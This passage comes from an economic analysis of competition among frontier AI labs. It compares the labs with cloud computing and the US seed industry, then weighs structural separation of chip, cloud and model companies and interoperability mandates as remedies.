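Gil made this forecast in 2023. He considered a market with one winner, like the chip manufacturer TSMC, and one in which many small models did as well as the large ones. He thought three or four strong competitors were more likely, because each generation of models cost several times more than the last, so few companies could keep up, and because OpenAI customers told him they wanted a second supplier for bargaining power. He expected the market to fragment if larger models stopped bringing large improvements. In a later essay, *Things I Don't Know About AI*, he again predicted an oligopoly, "barring AGI", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

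Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, gave a similar reason without predicting how many companies would survive. He said in 2025 that labs had no network effects and that their only lasting advantage was access to capital (Fortune, 2025).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the comparison in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects three or four labs because entry is as hard as it is in cloud, and he expects them to make some profit. He also thinks models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even in the kinds of coding they are good at, which should help labs avoid a price war. But he acknowledges that AI may learn to build AI models by itself, which could spread that ability through the whole economy. Amodei's company is selling shares, so he has an interest in forecasting a few profitable labs.

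Amodei's reasoning uses the model of N equal firms described earlier, in which each firm keeps 1/N of its revenue before paying its fixed costs. Each of three firms would keep 33 cents of every dollar, and each of four would keep 25 cents. AWS and Google Cloud keep more than 33 cents even after paying for their data centres. The small number of rivals therefore does not fully explain cloud profits, and the CMA's findings suggest that much of the remaining profit comes from customers who cannot easily switch providers.

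The forecast is weakest on differentiation. Amodei calls cloud "very undifferentiated", which is roughly true of storage and raw computing, but the CMA found that differences in features and interfaces were a major obstacle to switching. Differences between AI models have so far had nearly the opposite effect, leading customers to pay for two labs and shift spending between them. AWS has led its market for well over a decade, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI changed places within a year. Even Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026 was less than half of AWS's.

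There may also be fewer labs than the forecast implies. Two of them already receive 86 percent of enterprise spending on model APIs. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that two labs would soon control most of the world's computing power. If they outbid everyone else for chips, the price of compute would rise for any third lab. Cloud companies didn't face that problem on the same scale while they were growing, because chips were easier to get.

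### Comparing cloud computing with AI

| Question | Cloud computing | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the fixed cost compared with demand? | Large for a newcomer, which needs a wide range of services, but spending on servers rises roughly with use | Larger: Anthropic spent at least 40 percent of its first-half revenue on compute other than serving customers |
| How long does the asset last? | Decades for buildings and several years for servers | Months for a leading model, though research methods carry over to the next |
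| Can one firm serve everyone? | Only by building continually, and GPU clouds grew when AI chips were scarce | Only with enough chips, which Anthropic had to rent at short notice in the third quarter |
| How costly is switching? | High: fewer than 1 percent of customers switch each year | Lower: customers often pay two labs and move spending between them |
| Who controls the inputs that rivals need? | Nvidia for AI chips, and Microsoft for widely used business software | Nvidia, and cloud companies that also train or sell models |

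The largest difference between the two markets is that customers can switch AI models more easily than clouds. That gap could shrink if models become harder to switch or clouds become easier to leave. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, says that customers want to run AI close to their data and applications, most of which he says are already on AWS. If companies come to choose only among the models their cloud provider offers, AI labs will depend on the providers to reach customers, and a lab that a provider favours could keep its customers even after a rival overtakes it. The CMA saw little sign of this in 2025 but expected AI to matter more in customers' choice of cloud. Meanwhile, AI coding agents can do some of the software rewriting that makes it expensive to leave a cloud. The CMA expects them to reduce that work at least somewhat, which would weaken one of the three largest providers' main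 protections against competition.

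## What does the seed industry show?

Until 1970, public institutions bred most new crop varieties in the United States, and farmers could replant seed from their own harvest. Today Bayer and Corteva supply about 70 percent of the country's corn seed and two-thirds of its soybean seed. Genetic engineering and the patents that protect it were the main causes of this concentration. Seeds are about as easy to copy as trained models, but seed companies can use the law to stop the copying.

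### From public breeding to patented traits

*Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that private seed companies once mainly multiplied and sold seed that public institutions had developed. Hybrid corn was the exception, because companies could keep the parent lines secret and a hybrid's offspring lose some of its qualities, so farmers have to buy new seed every season.

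In 1970 Congress created a certificate that let breeders of other crops stop competitors from selling their varieties without permission. Farmers could still replant the seed, and other breeders could still use a protected variety as a parent. Private varieties gradually replaced public ones in soybeans but not in wheat.

Patents removed both exceptions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that inventors could patent engineered organisms. A 1985 decision applied this to crop traits, the characteristics a plant passes on to its offspring, such as tolerance of a weedkiller. The Court extended it to whole new varieties in 2001. Engineered corn, soybeans and cotton reached the market in the late 1990s, and by 2020 about 55 percent of harvested US cropland carried at least one engineered trait.

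In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that this protection covers seed grown from patented seed. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, planted them, sprayed the field with the weedkiller glyphosate, and saved seed from the plants that survived. He argued that Monsanto's rights had ended with the first sale of the beans, but the Court ruled that each planting made new copies of a patented product. Otherwise, a farmer could have paid Monsanto once and grown the seed indefinitely.

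Public breeders now matter mostly in crops that companies have not engineered. Between 2001 and 2021, public institutions received 4 percent of the certificates for new varieties of the main engineered crops, 33 percent for other crops and 42 percent for wheat. These figures count varieties, not the area planted with them, and exclude patents.

### What a new trait costs

Developing an engineered trait and getting it approved costs about $115 million and takes 16.5 years, according to a survey of BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta described in AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) reports that a similar survey in 2011 found $136 million and 13.1 years. In the newer survey, the regulatory phase accounts for about $43 million of the cost (38 percent) and more than eight years of the time (51 percent). The companies that supplied these figures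 want lighter regulation, which gives them a reason to estimate high.

Developing a second trait for corn would cost about 1.5 percent of the $7.9 billion that American farmers spend on corn seed each year. The delay is a greater obstacle. A company that needs a 10 percent annual return must earn $4.82 for every dollar it spends 16.5 years before launch, or $3.49 if the wait is 13.1 years. Public institutions commercialized a few engineered crops before 2000, including a papaya, but most public developers and many smaller companies have since left the field.

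A trait also has to go into varieties that farmers already want, so companies with promising traits bought companies with good seed and sales networks. Monsanto's share of US corn seed sales rose from 11 percent in 2000–03 to 34 percent in 2008–11.

### Licensing and mergers

Monsanto also licensed its traits to competing seed companies. In 2009, US farmers planted traits that Monsanto owned or licensed on 95 percent of soybean acres and 81 percent of corn acres, although its own brands had only about 28 percent of soybean seed sales and 34 percent of corn seed sales. Its share of seed sales therefore understated its influence, much as counting Microsoft separately from OpenAI understates OpenAI's influence. The largest companies also license traits to one another, which can reduce or eliminate the fees they pay.

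| Share of US seed sales | Corn, 2000–03 | Corn, 2018–20 | Soybeans, 2000–03 | Soybeans, 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto (part of Bayer since 2018) | 11% | 33% | 22% | 28% |
| DuPont and Dow (now Corteva) | 41% | 38% | 22% | 38% |
| Syngenta | 5% | 5% | 3% | 9% |
| All others | 43% | 23% | 53% | 25% |

MacDonald and colleagues estimated the 2018–20 figures by adding together the merging companies' 2016–17 shares. The resulting Herfindahl-Hirschman index is roughly 2,650 for corn and 2,300 for soybeans, well below the 4,100 for enterprise spending on AI models.

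Six companies dominated the world's seed and farm chemical markets in 2015, and five of them took part in the mergers that followed. Dow and DuPont merged in 2017 and later spun off their farm businesses as Corteva. ChemChina, a Chinese state-owned company, bought Syngenta for $43 billion in 2017, and Bayer bought Monsanto for $66 billion in 2018. Supporters argued that the combined companies could afford more research and could develop seeds and chemicals together. Critics expected them to raise prices and innovate less with fewer rivals. The four companies left after the mergers hold more than half of the world's seed supply, according to *Four firms control more than half of the world's seed supply* (Gioino, 2026).

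The US markets for corn and soybean seed were already concentrated before these deals. ChemChina did not sell seed, so its purchase removed no seed competitor. Dow and DuPont did compete in seeds, but the only businesses the US Justice Department required them to sell were in pesticides and other chemicals. Brazil made Dow sell its Brazilian corn seed business.

### What happened to the businesses BASF bought

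Bayer's purchase of Monsanto raised more serious concerns. The two were the leading suppliers of engineered cotton seed, and Bayer had begun to take soybean customers from Monsanto with a trait that lets the plants tolerate a different weedkiller. Bayer also sold Poncho, the only effective seed treatment against corn rootworm, to Monsanto's competitors. After the merger, the combined company could have charged those competitors more for Poncho or refused to supply them, which is known as foreclosure.

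The Justice Department allowed Bayer's purchase of Monsanto in 2018 only after Bayer agreed to sell businesses worth about $9 billion to BASF, a German chemical company with almost no seed business. BASF got Bayer's soybean, canola and vegetable seeds, its US cotton seeds, some seed treatments, and research projects. The government added Bayer's digital farming business so that BASF would have the same incentive and ability to innovate as Bayer. BASF paid €7.6 billion and took on about 4,500 employees (BASF, 2018). The American Antitrust Institute warned that BASF would have to run businesses in markets where it had no experience (*AAI Says Government Remedy in Monsanto Bayer Merger Raises Significant Execution Risk*).

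The results up to 2021 were mixed. BASF sold $1.97 billion of seeds and traits that year, compared with Bayer's $1.42 billion in 2015. Its InVigor canola seed had more than 55 percent of its main North American markets, according to BASF's *Segment Profile*. The cotton brands BASF bought fell from 20 percent of US planted area in 2016–17 to 10.5 percent in 2018–20, while the shares of Bayer, Corteva and the smaller company Americot rose. BASF still expected to have 35 percent of the market by 2025.

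The cotton brands' share had been falling since 2008–11, when it was 45 percent, so BASF may have inherited the decline. Still, Bayer gained share in one of the markets that had most worried the government, despite a sale meant to preserve competition.

### Did concentration raise seed prices?

Seed prices in the United States rose by 270 percent between 1990 and 2020, while crop prices rose by 56 percent. Seed prices for corn, soybeans and cotton, the main engineered crops, rose by 463 percent, so a farmer in 2020 had to sell about 3.6 times as much of the harvest as in 1990 to buy the same amount of that seed.

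Much of this increase paid for better seed. Insect-resistant crops need less insecticide, and weedkiller-tolerant crops save labour, machinery and fuel. MacDonald and colleagues cite an estimate by Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) that engineered traits in corn and soybeans added more than $5 billion a year to the US economy. Seed companies received 56 percent of the gain and farmers kept 44 percent, so the traits were worth more to farmers than they cost. But the estimate compares engineered seed with seed that lacks the traits, and farmers might have kept more if several companies had sold equivalent traits.

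Seed companies spent only a small part of their extra revenue on research. The seven largest raised their spending on crop research from under $2 billion in 1990 to over $7 billion in 2014, but that spending stayed at about 10 percent of their sales of seeds and chemicals. Spending that rises in step with the market resembles Sutton's endogenous sunk costs. The increase also sped up innovation, with the average commercial life of a new corn hybrid falling from four or five years in 1997 to under three by 2009.

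Economists disagree about how much of the price increase came from concentration. MacDonald and colleagues report that the OECD's *Concentration in Seed Markets*, a 2018 study of several crops in the United States and Europe, found no significant correlation between concentration and field-crop seed prices. In Europe, it also found no significant link between concentration and how often companies introduced new varieties. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023) attributes both higher research spending and greater market power to stronger patent protection.

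These findings can both be right. If ten seed brands license one company's trait, the seed market looks competitive, but the price of every bag includes that company's royalty. A study that compares seed brands' market shares can miss this market power. The timing of price changes also suggests that market power came from trait licensing. Engineered seed became much more expensive in the 2000s, as the traits spread, and its price then fell somewhat, even though the largest mergers came later. However, crop prices were also weak when seed prices fell, which limited what farmers could pay.

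### After the patents expire

Patents last 20 years, so generic traits should eventually bring prices down. Monsanto's patent on its first glyphosate-tolerant soybean expired in 2015, but the company had already introduced a newer patented version. Its patent on NK603, a glyphosate-tolerance trait in corn, expired in November 2022. Clayton (2026) reports in *Bayer Asks Court to Throw Out Latham Antitrust Case* that more than 90 percent of US commercial seed corn contains NK603.

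Latham, a family-owned seed company in Iowa, sued Bayer in April 2026. According to *Latham Sues Bayer, Alleging Monopoly* (Neeley, 2026), Latham alleges that no viable generic competitor has appeared and that Bayer kept collecting royalties after the patent expired. Latham says that when it refused to stop breeding its own corn, Bayer's brands offered its customers discounts of $50 to $70 a unit. It claims the brands' prices were lower than the royalty it paid Bayer to sell the same seed. Latham sold its seed brand in 2024.

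Bayer has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that Latham could have ended its licence when the patent expired, that the licence also covered newer traits, and that nothing prevents anyone from developing generic seed. Corteva similarly challenged its own licence, and a court upheld the agreement in 2024. Corteva later paid Bayer $610 million in a settlement that ended Corteva's per-unit royalties on NK603 and gave it licences to other products.

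Generic seed faces a further obstacle even without restrictive contracts. Each country that grows or imports an engineered crop may require approval, which the patent holder normally pays to maintain. If an approval lapses, farmers can no longer use the trait commercially in that country, so a generic supplier may have to take on these costs.

Antitrust officials have recently targeted loyalty programs. In May 2026, Bayer promised that for seven years it would not reinstate two terms, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Secures Seed Tying and Loyalty Program Commitments from Bayer*. One had tied independent seed companies' discounts to sales targets for both corn and soybeans, and the other had discouraged those companies from licensing competitors' technology. KBIA (2026) reports that Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, called the agreement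 too modest to help farmers much. In September, Corteva agreed to pay 12 states $35 million and end a crop loyalty program, according to DTN's *Corteva to Pay $35M to 12 States, End Crop Loyalty Program* (2026). In 2022, regulators had accused Corteva and Syngenta of using such programs to keep generic pesticides off the market.

Patents can also restrict research. Corteva accused Inari, a smaller seed technology company, of infringing its patents by studying seed samples that Corteva had deposited to obtain those patents. The Justice Department argued in May that patent owners cannot block study that only seeks to understand an invention (Bloomberg Law, *Corteva Seed-Tech Case Draws DOJ Caution on Broad Patent Rights*, 2026). The companies settled three days into the trial (Law360, *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*).

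### Comparing seeds with AI

| Question | Seeds | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the fixed cost compared with demand? | Small: about $115m for a trait, against $7.9bn a year in US corn seed sales | Large: research costs Anthropic far more than serving its customers |
| How long does the asset last? | 20 years for a trait patent, but under three for a typical corn hybrid | Months for a leading model |
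| Can one firm serve everyone? | Yes for a trait, through licences, but varieties have to suit local conditions | Only with enough chips |
| How costly is switching? | Low for farmers, who can choose a new brand each season, but higher for seed companies tied to one trait supplier | Low, since many businesses already pay two labs |
| Who controls the inputs that rivals need? | Trait owners that also sell seed | Nvidia, and cloud companies that also train or sell models |

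Few companies own seed traits, largely because patents and approval rules keep competitors from copying a successful trait for many years. Based on development cost alone, we would expect seeds to have more suppliers than AI. AI labs have no equivalent protection, since a rival can train its own model to write code or answer legal questions without copying the leader's. Requiring years of approval for each new model could give the leading labs a similar advantage over fast followers.

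Latham's complaint is also relevant to companies that build applications on a lab's model. A coding-tool company may pay a lab for every token while the lab sells its own coding agent to the same customers. If a subscription to the lab's agent cost less than the tokens the tool company needed, it would be in the position Latham describes. But it could switch to another lab's model as long as several labs still offered good ones.

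## Would separating chip, cloud and model companies help?

Structural separation is a rule that bars a company from owning businesses at two layers of an industry. In AI, it would mainly separate chip and cloud companies from model companies. Google does all three, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia own shares in labs that buy from them. Separation would remove Google's reason to favour its own models when it rents chips to competitors. But it could also make computing power more expensive, and the leading labs already rent from several clouds, so the case for separation is weaker than it was in the telephone industry.

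### Who owns what

| Investor | Interest in frontier labs | Computing power the labs have agreed to buy or use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025) and up to $5bn invested in Anthropic | $250bn from OpenAI and at least $44.9bn from Anthropic |
| Amazon | Roughly 14% to 17% of Anthropic (June 2026) | At least $110.0bn from Anthropic |
| Google | All of Google DeepMind and about 14% of Anthropic | At least $121.3bn from Anthropic |
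| Nvidia | Up to $10bn invested in Anthropic, and shares in OpenAI | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems planned for OpenAI |

Microsoft announced a 27 percent stake in OpenAI when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, though later investors have probably diluted it. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $135 billion to $160 billion in June, when Anthropic was worth $965 billion. It also reported that a contract caps Google's stake. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main suppliers, therefore owned nearly a third of the company.

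When chip and cloud companies invest in a model company, the same deal usually includes a promise to buy from them. In April 2026 Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Fortune (2025) reported a similar deal in which Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Some investors worry that such deals overstate demand for AI, because part of the money returns to the companies that invested it.

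In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of the contracts behind the early partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies received shares and rights to some of the labs' revenue, along with certain rights to be consulted, exercise control or demand exclusivity. The labs got discounted computing power but had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for labs to switch clouds, give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs, and leave other developers with less access to chips and skilled staff. They did not conclude that the contracts were illegal.

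Some of the terms have since loosened. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and Anthropic now buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. OpenAI has still depended heavily on Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Microsoft received about 81 percent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products.

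Nvidia's investments have grown the fastest. In July 2026, Nvidia reported stakes worth $47.9 billion in mostly private companies, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It also owns shares in cloud companies that buy its chips, including a $4.7 billion stake in CoreWeave, according to TechSpot.

In August Nvidia went further and guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio that an OpenAI affiliate will use. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The leases last 20 years, but the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. Nvidia owns no part of the site, and its exclusivity comes from the contract rather than from its shares in OpenAI, so a rule that covered only ownership would not prevent the arrangement.

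### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and data. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion, or about twelve days of Nvidia's revenue. According to Nvidia's announcement, the site has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models. Nvidia promised to keep the site open to every model builder and to let people use it without Nvidia chips.

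Even so, many in the industry wonder whether the purchase will subtly push developers towards Nvidia's hardware, Fortune (2026) reported that month. Nvidia could keep its promise and still make its chips the default, or ensure that new models run well on them first. Nvidia sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended in July. At that rate, even a 1 percent increase in sales from such influence would bring in about $3.6 billion a year.

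The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of an important channel for distributing AI models, and whether Nvidia could use that control to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department has also been investigating Nvidia's sales practices and investments for years. In September it was reportedly examining a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and hired its top executives. Officials want to know whether Nvidia avoided buying Groq outright to escape a merger review.

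Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) expected competition officials in Paris and Brussels to take an interest too. Stanciuc's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026) reported that in July the French authority described its existing case against Nvidia as nearly complete. The European Commission does not appear to have opened a review of the Hugging Face purchase.

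The Commission can review a purchase even if the companies' sales fall below its usual thresholds, as it did when Nvidia bought Run:ai, a maker of software for sharing chips between users. According to the law firm Weil, the Italian authority called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions. Nvidia still asked an EU court to annul the Commission's decision to take the case (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025).

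In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the main issue in both the US and the EU to be neutrality towards different makes of chip. Regulators could approve the purchase of Hugging Face on condition that Nvidia keeps its openness pledge, but they would then have to check for years how Hugging Face treats other companies' chips. Supporters of structural separation want to avoid such supervision.

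### What the proposals would separate

Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning tends towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, another law professor, later made a fuller proposal in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, models and applications. Cloud companies would sell computing power to everyone, much as electricity companies sell power. They would leave chips and cloud together for now, because one company may be able to design both better.

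The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists four possible separations within AI. Google, which works at every layer and makes the Gemini models, is a good example of how much they differ.

| Proposal | What it would bar | What Google would probably have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud companies from owning models or applications | Split Google Cloud, perhaps with its chips, from Gemini, search and office software |
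| AI Now, option 1 | Cloud companies from selling general-purpose models | Give up either Google Cloud or Gemini |
| AI Now, option 2 | Large technology companies from owning cloud businesses | Give up Google Cloud and keep Gemini |
| AI Now, option 3 | Model companies from other AI markets | Separate Gemini from its chips, cloud and AI applications |
| AI Now, option 4 | Chip designers from investing in AI developers | Sell its Anthropic shares, and perhaps separate from Gemini |

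AI Now's third option would also stop OpenAI and Anthropic from selling their own coding agents, a business that Menlo Ventures estimated at $24 billion in sales this year. A ban on cloud companies making models would affect SpaceXAI, which trains models and rents chips to Anthropic. SpaceXAI is a new competitor in both markets, so the ban could remove the kind of company it is meant to help unless lawmakers exempted smaller firms.

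AI Now does not name a law that would require any of this, and Narechania and Sitaraman describe a type of rule, not a draft bill. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass such a law. A court can also split up a company that broke antitrust law, but Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that such cases would succeed in AI. They cite a 2009 decision involving AT&T, which sold broadband lines to competing internet providers at high wholesale prices while charging its own customers low retail prices. The Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell to its competitors and so did not have to give them a fair margin. A lab that accused its cloud provider of the same tactic would face that precedent.

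US authorities have come closest to requiring separation in the Google search case. After a judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, the Justice Department asked in 2024 for an order making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped that request in March 2025 and asked only that Google give notice of new AI investments. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, considers the notice requirement excessive in such a young market.

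Barnett, a law professor, disagrees with supporters of separation about when to act. Barnett points out that digital leaders often lose their position suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that AI models change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, and that companies become harder to regulate as they gain political power. The evidence is mixed, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI within a year but the same three companies have led cloud computing for many years.

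### Foreclosure

The main argument for separation is that a company selling an input to its competitors can gain by withholding it. Whether it would gain depends on how much it earns from the sale and how many customers it would win from the competitor.

Suppose Google refuses to rent Anthropic $100 of computing power. Google Cloud keeps about 36 cents of each dollar as operating profit, so Google would lose about $36 in profit. Anthropic made $1.72 in sales for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so it might lose $172 in sales. If those customers moved to other labs in proportion to the market shares Menlo Ventures reports, Google would win a fifth of them, because it holds 9 of the 45 percentage points that Anthropic does not. Google would gain $34 in sales, before the cost of serving those customers, so it would lose money by refusing.

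Two other facts weaken Google's motive to withhold chips. Anthropic could rent replacement chips from Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceXAI, so Google would win fewer customers than the example assumes. Google also owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, so it loses money when Anthropic does badly. Forcing Google to sell those shares while letting it keep both its cloud and Gemini would give it more reason to withhold chips. The sale would also make Google compete a little harder, because it now loses about 14 cents of value for every dollar of profit that Gemini takes from Anthropic.

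A shortage of chips changes the result. If another company would pay the same $100 for the chips, Google loses nothing by refusing Anthropic and gains from any customer it wins as a result. Chips were scarce enough in the third quarter for Anthropic to pay high prices for $5 billion of compute at short notice. Long contracts protect the capacity Anthropic has already reserved, but a lab that needs more chips, or a new lab with no contract, would have to buy from companies that may prefer to keep them.

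### Double markup

Double markup is the main economic argument against separation. If one company with market power supplies another that also has market power, each adds its own profit to the price. A single company that owned both businesses would charge less and earn more than the two combined.

Suppose customers buy 100 – P units of an AI service at price P, and the computing power for each unit costs 20 to provide. An integrated monopolist's profit is (P – 20) × (100 – P), which is highest when P is 60. At that price it sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

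When one company sells the computing power and another sells the service, the supplier charges the service company a price w per unit. The service company maximizes its profit by charging customers halfway between w and 100, so it buys (100 – w)/2 units. The supplier's profit is (w – 20) × (100 – w)/2, which is highest when w is 60. The service company then charges 80 and sells only 20 units. The supplier makes 800 and the service company makes 400, for a total of 1,200. Customers pay more and the two companies together earn less than when one company does both.

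The result depends on how many companies compete at each layer. The third row of the table uses the model described earlier, in which equal firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

| Market structure | Price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| One integrated monopolist | 60 | 40 |
| Two monopolists, one at each layer | 80 | 20 |
| One compute supplier and three labs | 70 | 30 |
| One compute supplier and many labs | 60 | 40 |
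| Many compute suppliers and many labs | 20 | 80 |

Integration is better than two separate monopolies but much worse than competition at both layers. If integration lets a company shut out its rivals, customers may lose more from the missing competition than they save by paying one markup instead of two.

Contracts can also remove a double markup without common ownership. In the example, the supplier could sell computing power at its cost of 20 and charge the service company a fixed fee. The service company would then charge 60, the price an integrated company would choose, and the two could share the 1,600 profit. Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud providers work a little like this fixed fee.

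Narechania and Sitaraman would add a nondiscrimination rule, because a cloud company that owns no lab could still favour one lab over another. They suggest that cloud companies publish uniform prices. Such a rule could prohibit the individual contracts that limit the double markup, unless regulators let cloud companies offer every customer the same fixed-fee contract.

Markups are large in both chips and cloud today. Nvidia's chip and networking division kept 71 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit in the quarter that ended in July, and Amazon's cloud business kept 39 cents in the third quarter. A lab that rents Nvidia chips from Amazon pays both markups. Google avoids much of Nvidia's markup by designing its own chips, which is a good reason to let a company keep both its chip and cloud businesses.

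Separating Google Cloud from Gemini would add a markup to Gemini's computing costs. At a 36 percent margin, a service that costs Google $64 to provide sells for $100, so paying full price would raise the computing bill of Gemini's owner by about 56 percent. A customer that large would probably negotiate a discount. The new cloud company could treat Google's rivals more fairly, but separation could also weaken Gemini, which is now one of the few serious challengers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

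### What separation did in other industries

Narechania and Sitaraman use railroad law as a model for separating AI companies. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred US railroads from carrying goods in which they had an interest, with an exception for timber. Its main target was coal, because railroads that owned mines could serve their own mines better than competing ones. Narechania and Sitaraman do not measure the law's effect on prices or competition. The Supreme Court left a large gap in the law in 1909, when it ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company in which it only held shares, though later decisions limited this when the railroad controlled the mining company. Lawmakers separating AI companies would have to close the same gap, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia influence the leading labs through shares and contracts rather than outright ownership.

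Economists have better evidence from petrol stations. Six US states and the District of Columbia banned oil refiners from running their own stations, partly to protect independent dealers. Vita (2000), in *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control*, compared prices with those in other states and found that the laws raised the price of petrol by about 2.6 cents a gallon, which cost consumers more than $100 million a year. Refiners had several competitors, so there was little foreclosure to prevent, and the laws eliminated the savings from running both businesses together.

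Electricity networks are closer to the telephone case, because a town usually has only one set of power lines. In 1998, New Zealand passed a law requiring local network companies to separate from the businesses that generate and sell electricity. Nillesen and Pollitt (2011), in *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Distribution*, found that the networks' costs fell and their service improved, but that competition between electricity sellers did not increase as the government had hoped.

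European governments have also separated power grids from generation, though many allowed a grid to stay in the same corporate group if separate managers ran it. *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) estimated that a medium-sized utility with both a grid and power plants had costs about 14 percent lower than separate companies would have, and that the largest utilities saved more than 20 percent. Separation therefore has to increase competition substantially before customers benefit.

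The AT&T breakup led other companies to patent more, after Bell had controlled the only line into most homes. Cloud customers have more choice than telephone customers did then, but less than petrol customers. Three companies dominate the cloud market, and customers seldom switch, but labs can rent from all three and from newer suppliers. Separation would be easier to justify if the leading labs came to depend on one cloud company, or if the companies that make their own models bought most of the available chips.

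### What it would do to competition between labs

Barnett argues that cloud companies' investments in AI labs increased competition. In his account, cloud companies provide money and computing power to labs that have expertise in making models. Labs usually have several partners, so no single cloud company can easily shut the others out. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic supports his argument, since both relied on large technology companies' money when they overtook Google. Without that money, Google might have faced fewer rivals.

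Critics accept that the money helped labs enter the market but worry about the terms. The FTC staff's concern about sensitive information is credible because a cloud company can learn how much computing power a lab uses and plan its own products accordingly. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect cloud companies to give affiliated models better prices. A lab that has promised to spend $100 billion with one company cannot easily leave, even if it has several other suppliers.

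Younger labs have fewer alternatives to funding from chip and cloud companies than established labs do. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have pledged up to $48 billion to Anthropic, about a third of the $141 billion it has raised by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic can also sell shares to the public, so a ban on new investments from its suppliers would probably not stop it from competing. Nvidia already backs Reflection AI, a younger, small developer of open models, and Stan reports that the two are discussing a larger investment or a takeover. A ban on chip companies investing in labs would prevent a takeover but could also cut off the funding that lets Reflection AI compete.

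A narrower rule could allow suppliers to invest but prohibit the most harmful terms. Regulators could forbid suppliers to demand exclusivity, limit who within a cloud company may see a lab's technical information, and stop investors from requiring labs to spend the money on the investors' products. Banning that spending requirement would also make it clearer how much of a lab's spending on computing power reflects real demand. Investors might then offer less money, since they are partly paying for the promise of future sales. Regulators would also have to police contracts, which is more work than checking ownership. But the rule would cover deals that a ban on ownership would miss, such as Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

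## Would interoperability mandates keep the market open?

An interoperability mandate is a legal duty to let rivals' products connect or to let customers move their data and work. It aims to make a company easier to leave or compete with, without breaking it up as structural separation would. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest, with rules on switching cloud providers and an order that Google open Android phones to other companies' AI assistants. These duties would probably help OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller labs compete with companies that own phones and office software. But they would not make a leading model cheaper to develop, and EU law so far does little to help customers switch labs.

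### Four kinds of duty

| Duty | What a company must do | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Let customers take their data elsewhere | The loss of stored files and history | The cloud rules in the EU's Data Act |
| Compatible interfaces | Let other products connect to its own in a documented way | The cost of rewriting software | Microsoft's duty to license its protocols |
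| Access to an operating system or app | Give rivals the features its own products use | The advantage of owning the phone or app | The EU's Android decision |
| Data sharing | Give rivals data collected from its users | The head start that comes from having most of the users | EU and US orders on Google's search data |

Portability and compatible interfaces help customers switch suppliers. Rivals that struggle to win customers in the first place benefit more from access to phones and shared data. Requiring rival networks to connect would have helped telephone users in 1905, but it would add little in AI because ChatGPT users don't need to reach Claude users.

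### What is hard to move between models

The programming interface, or API, is the easiest part of a model to replace. Many model developers copied OpenAI's format for requests and answers, so a programmer can often switch models by changing a web address, an access key and the model's name. The programmer still has to check that instructions written for one model work with another.

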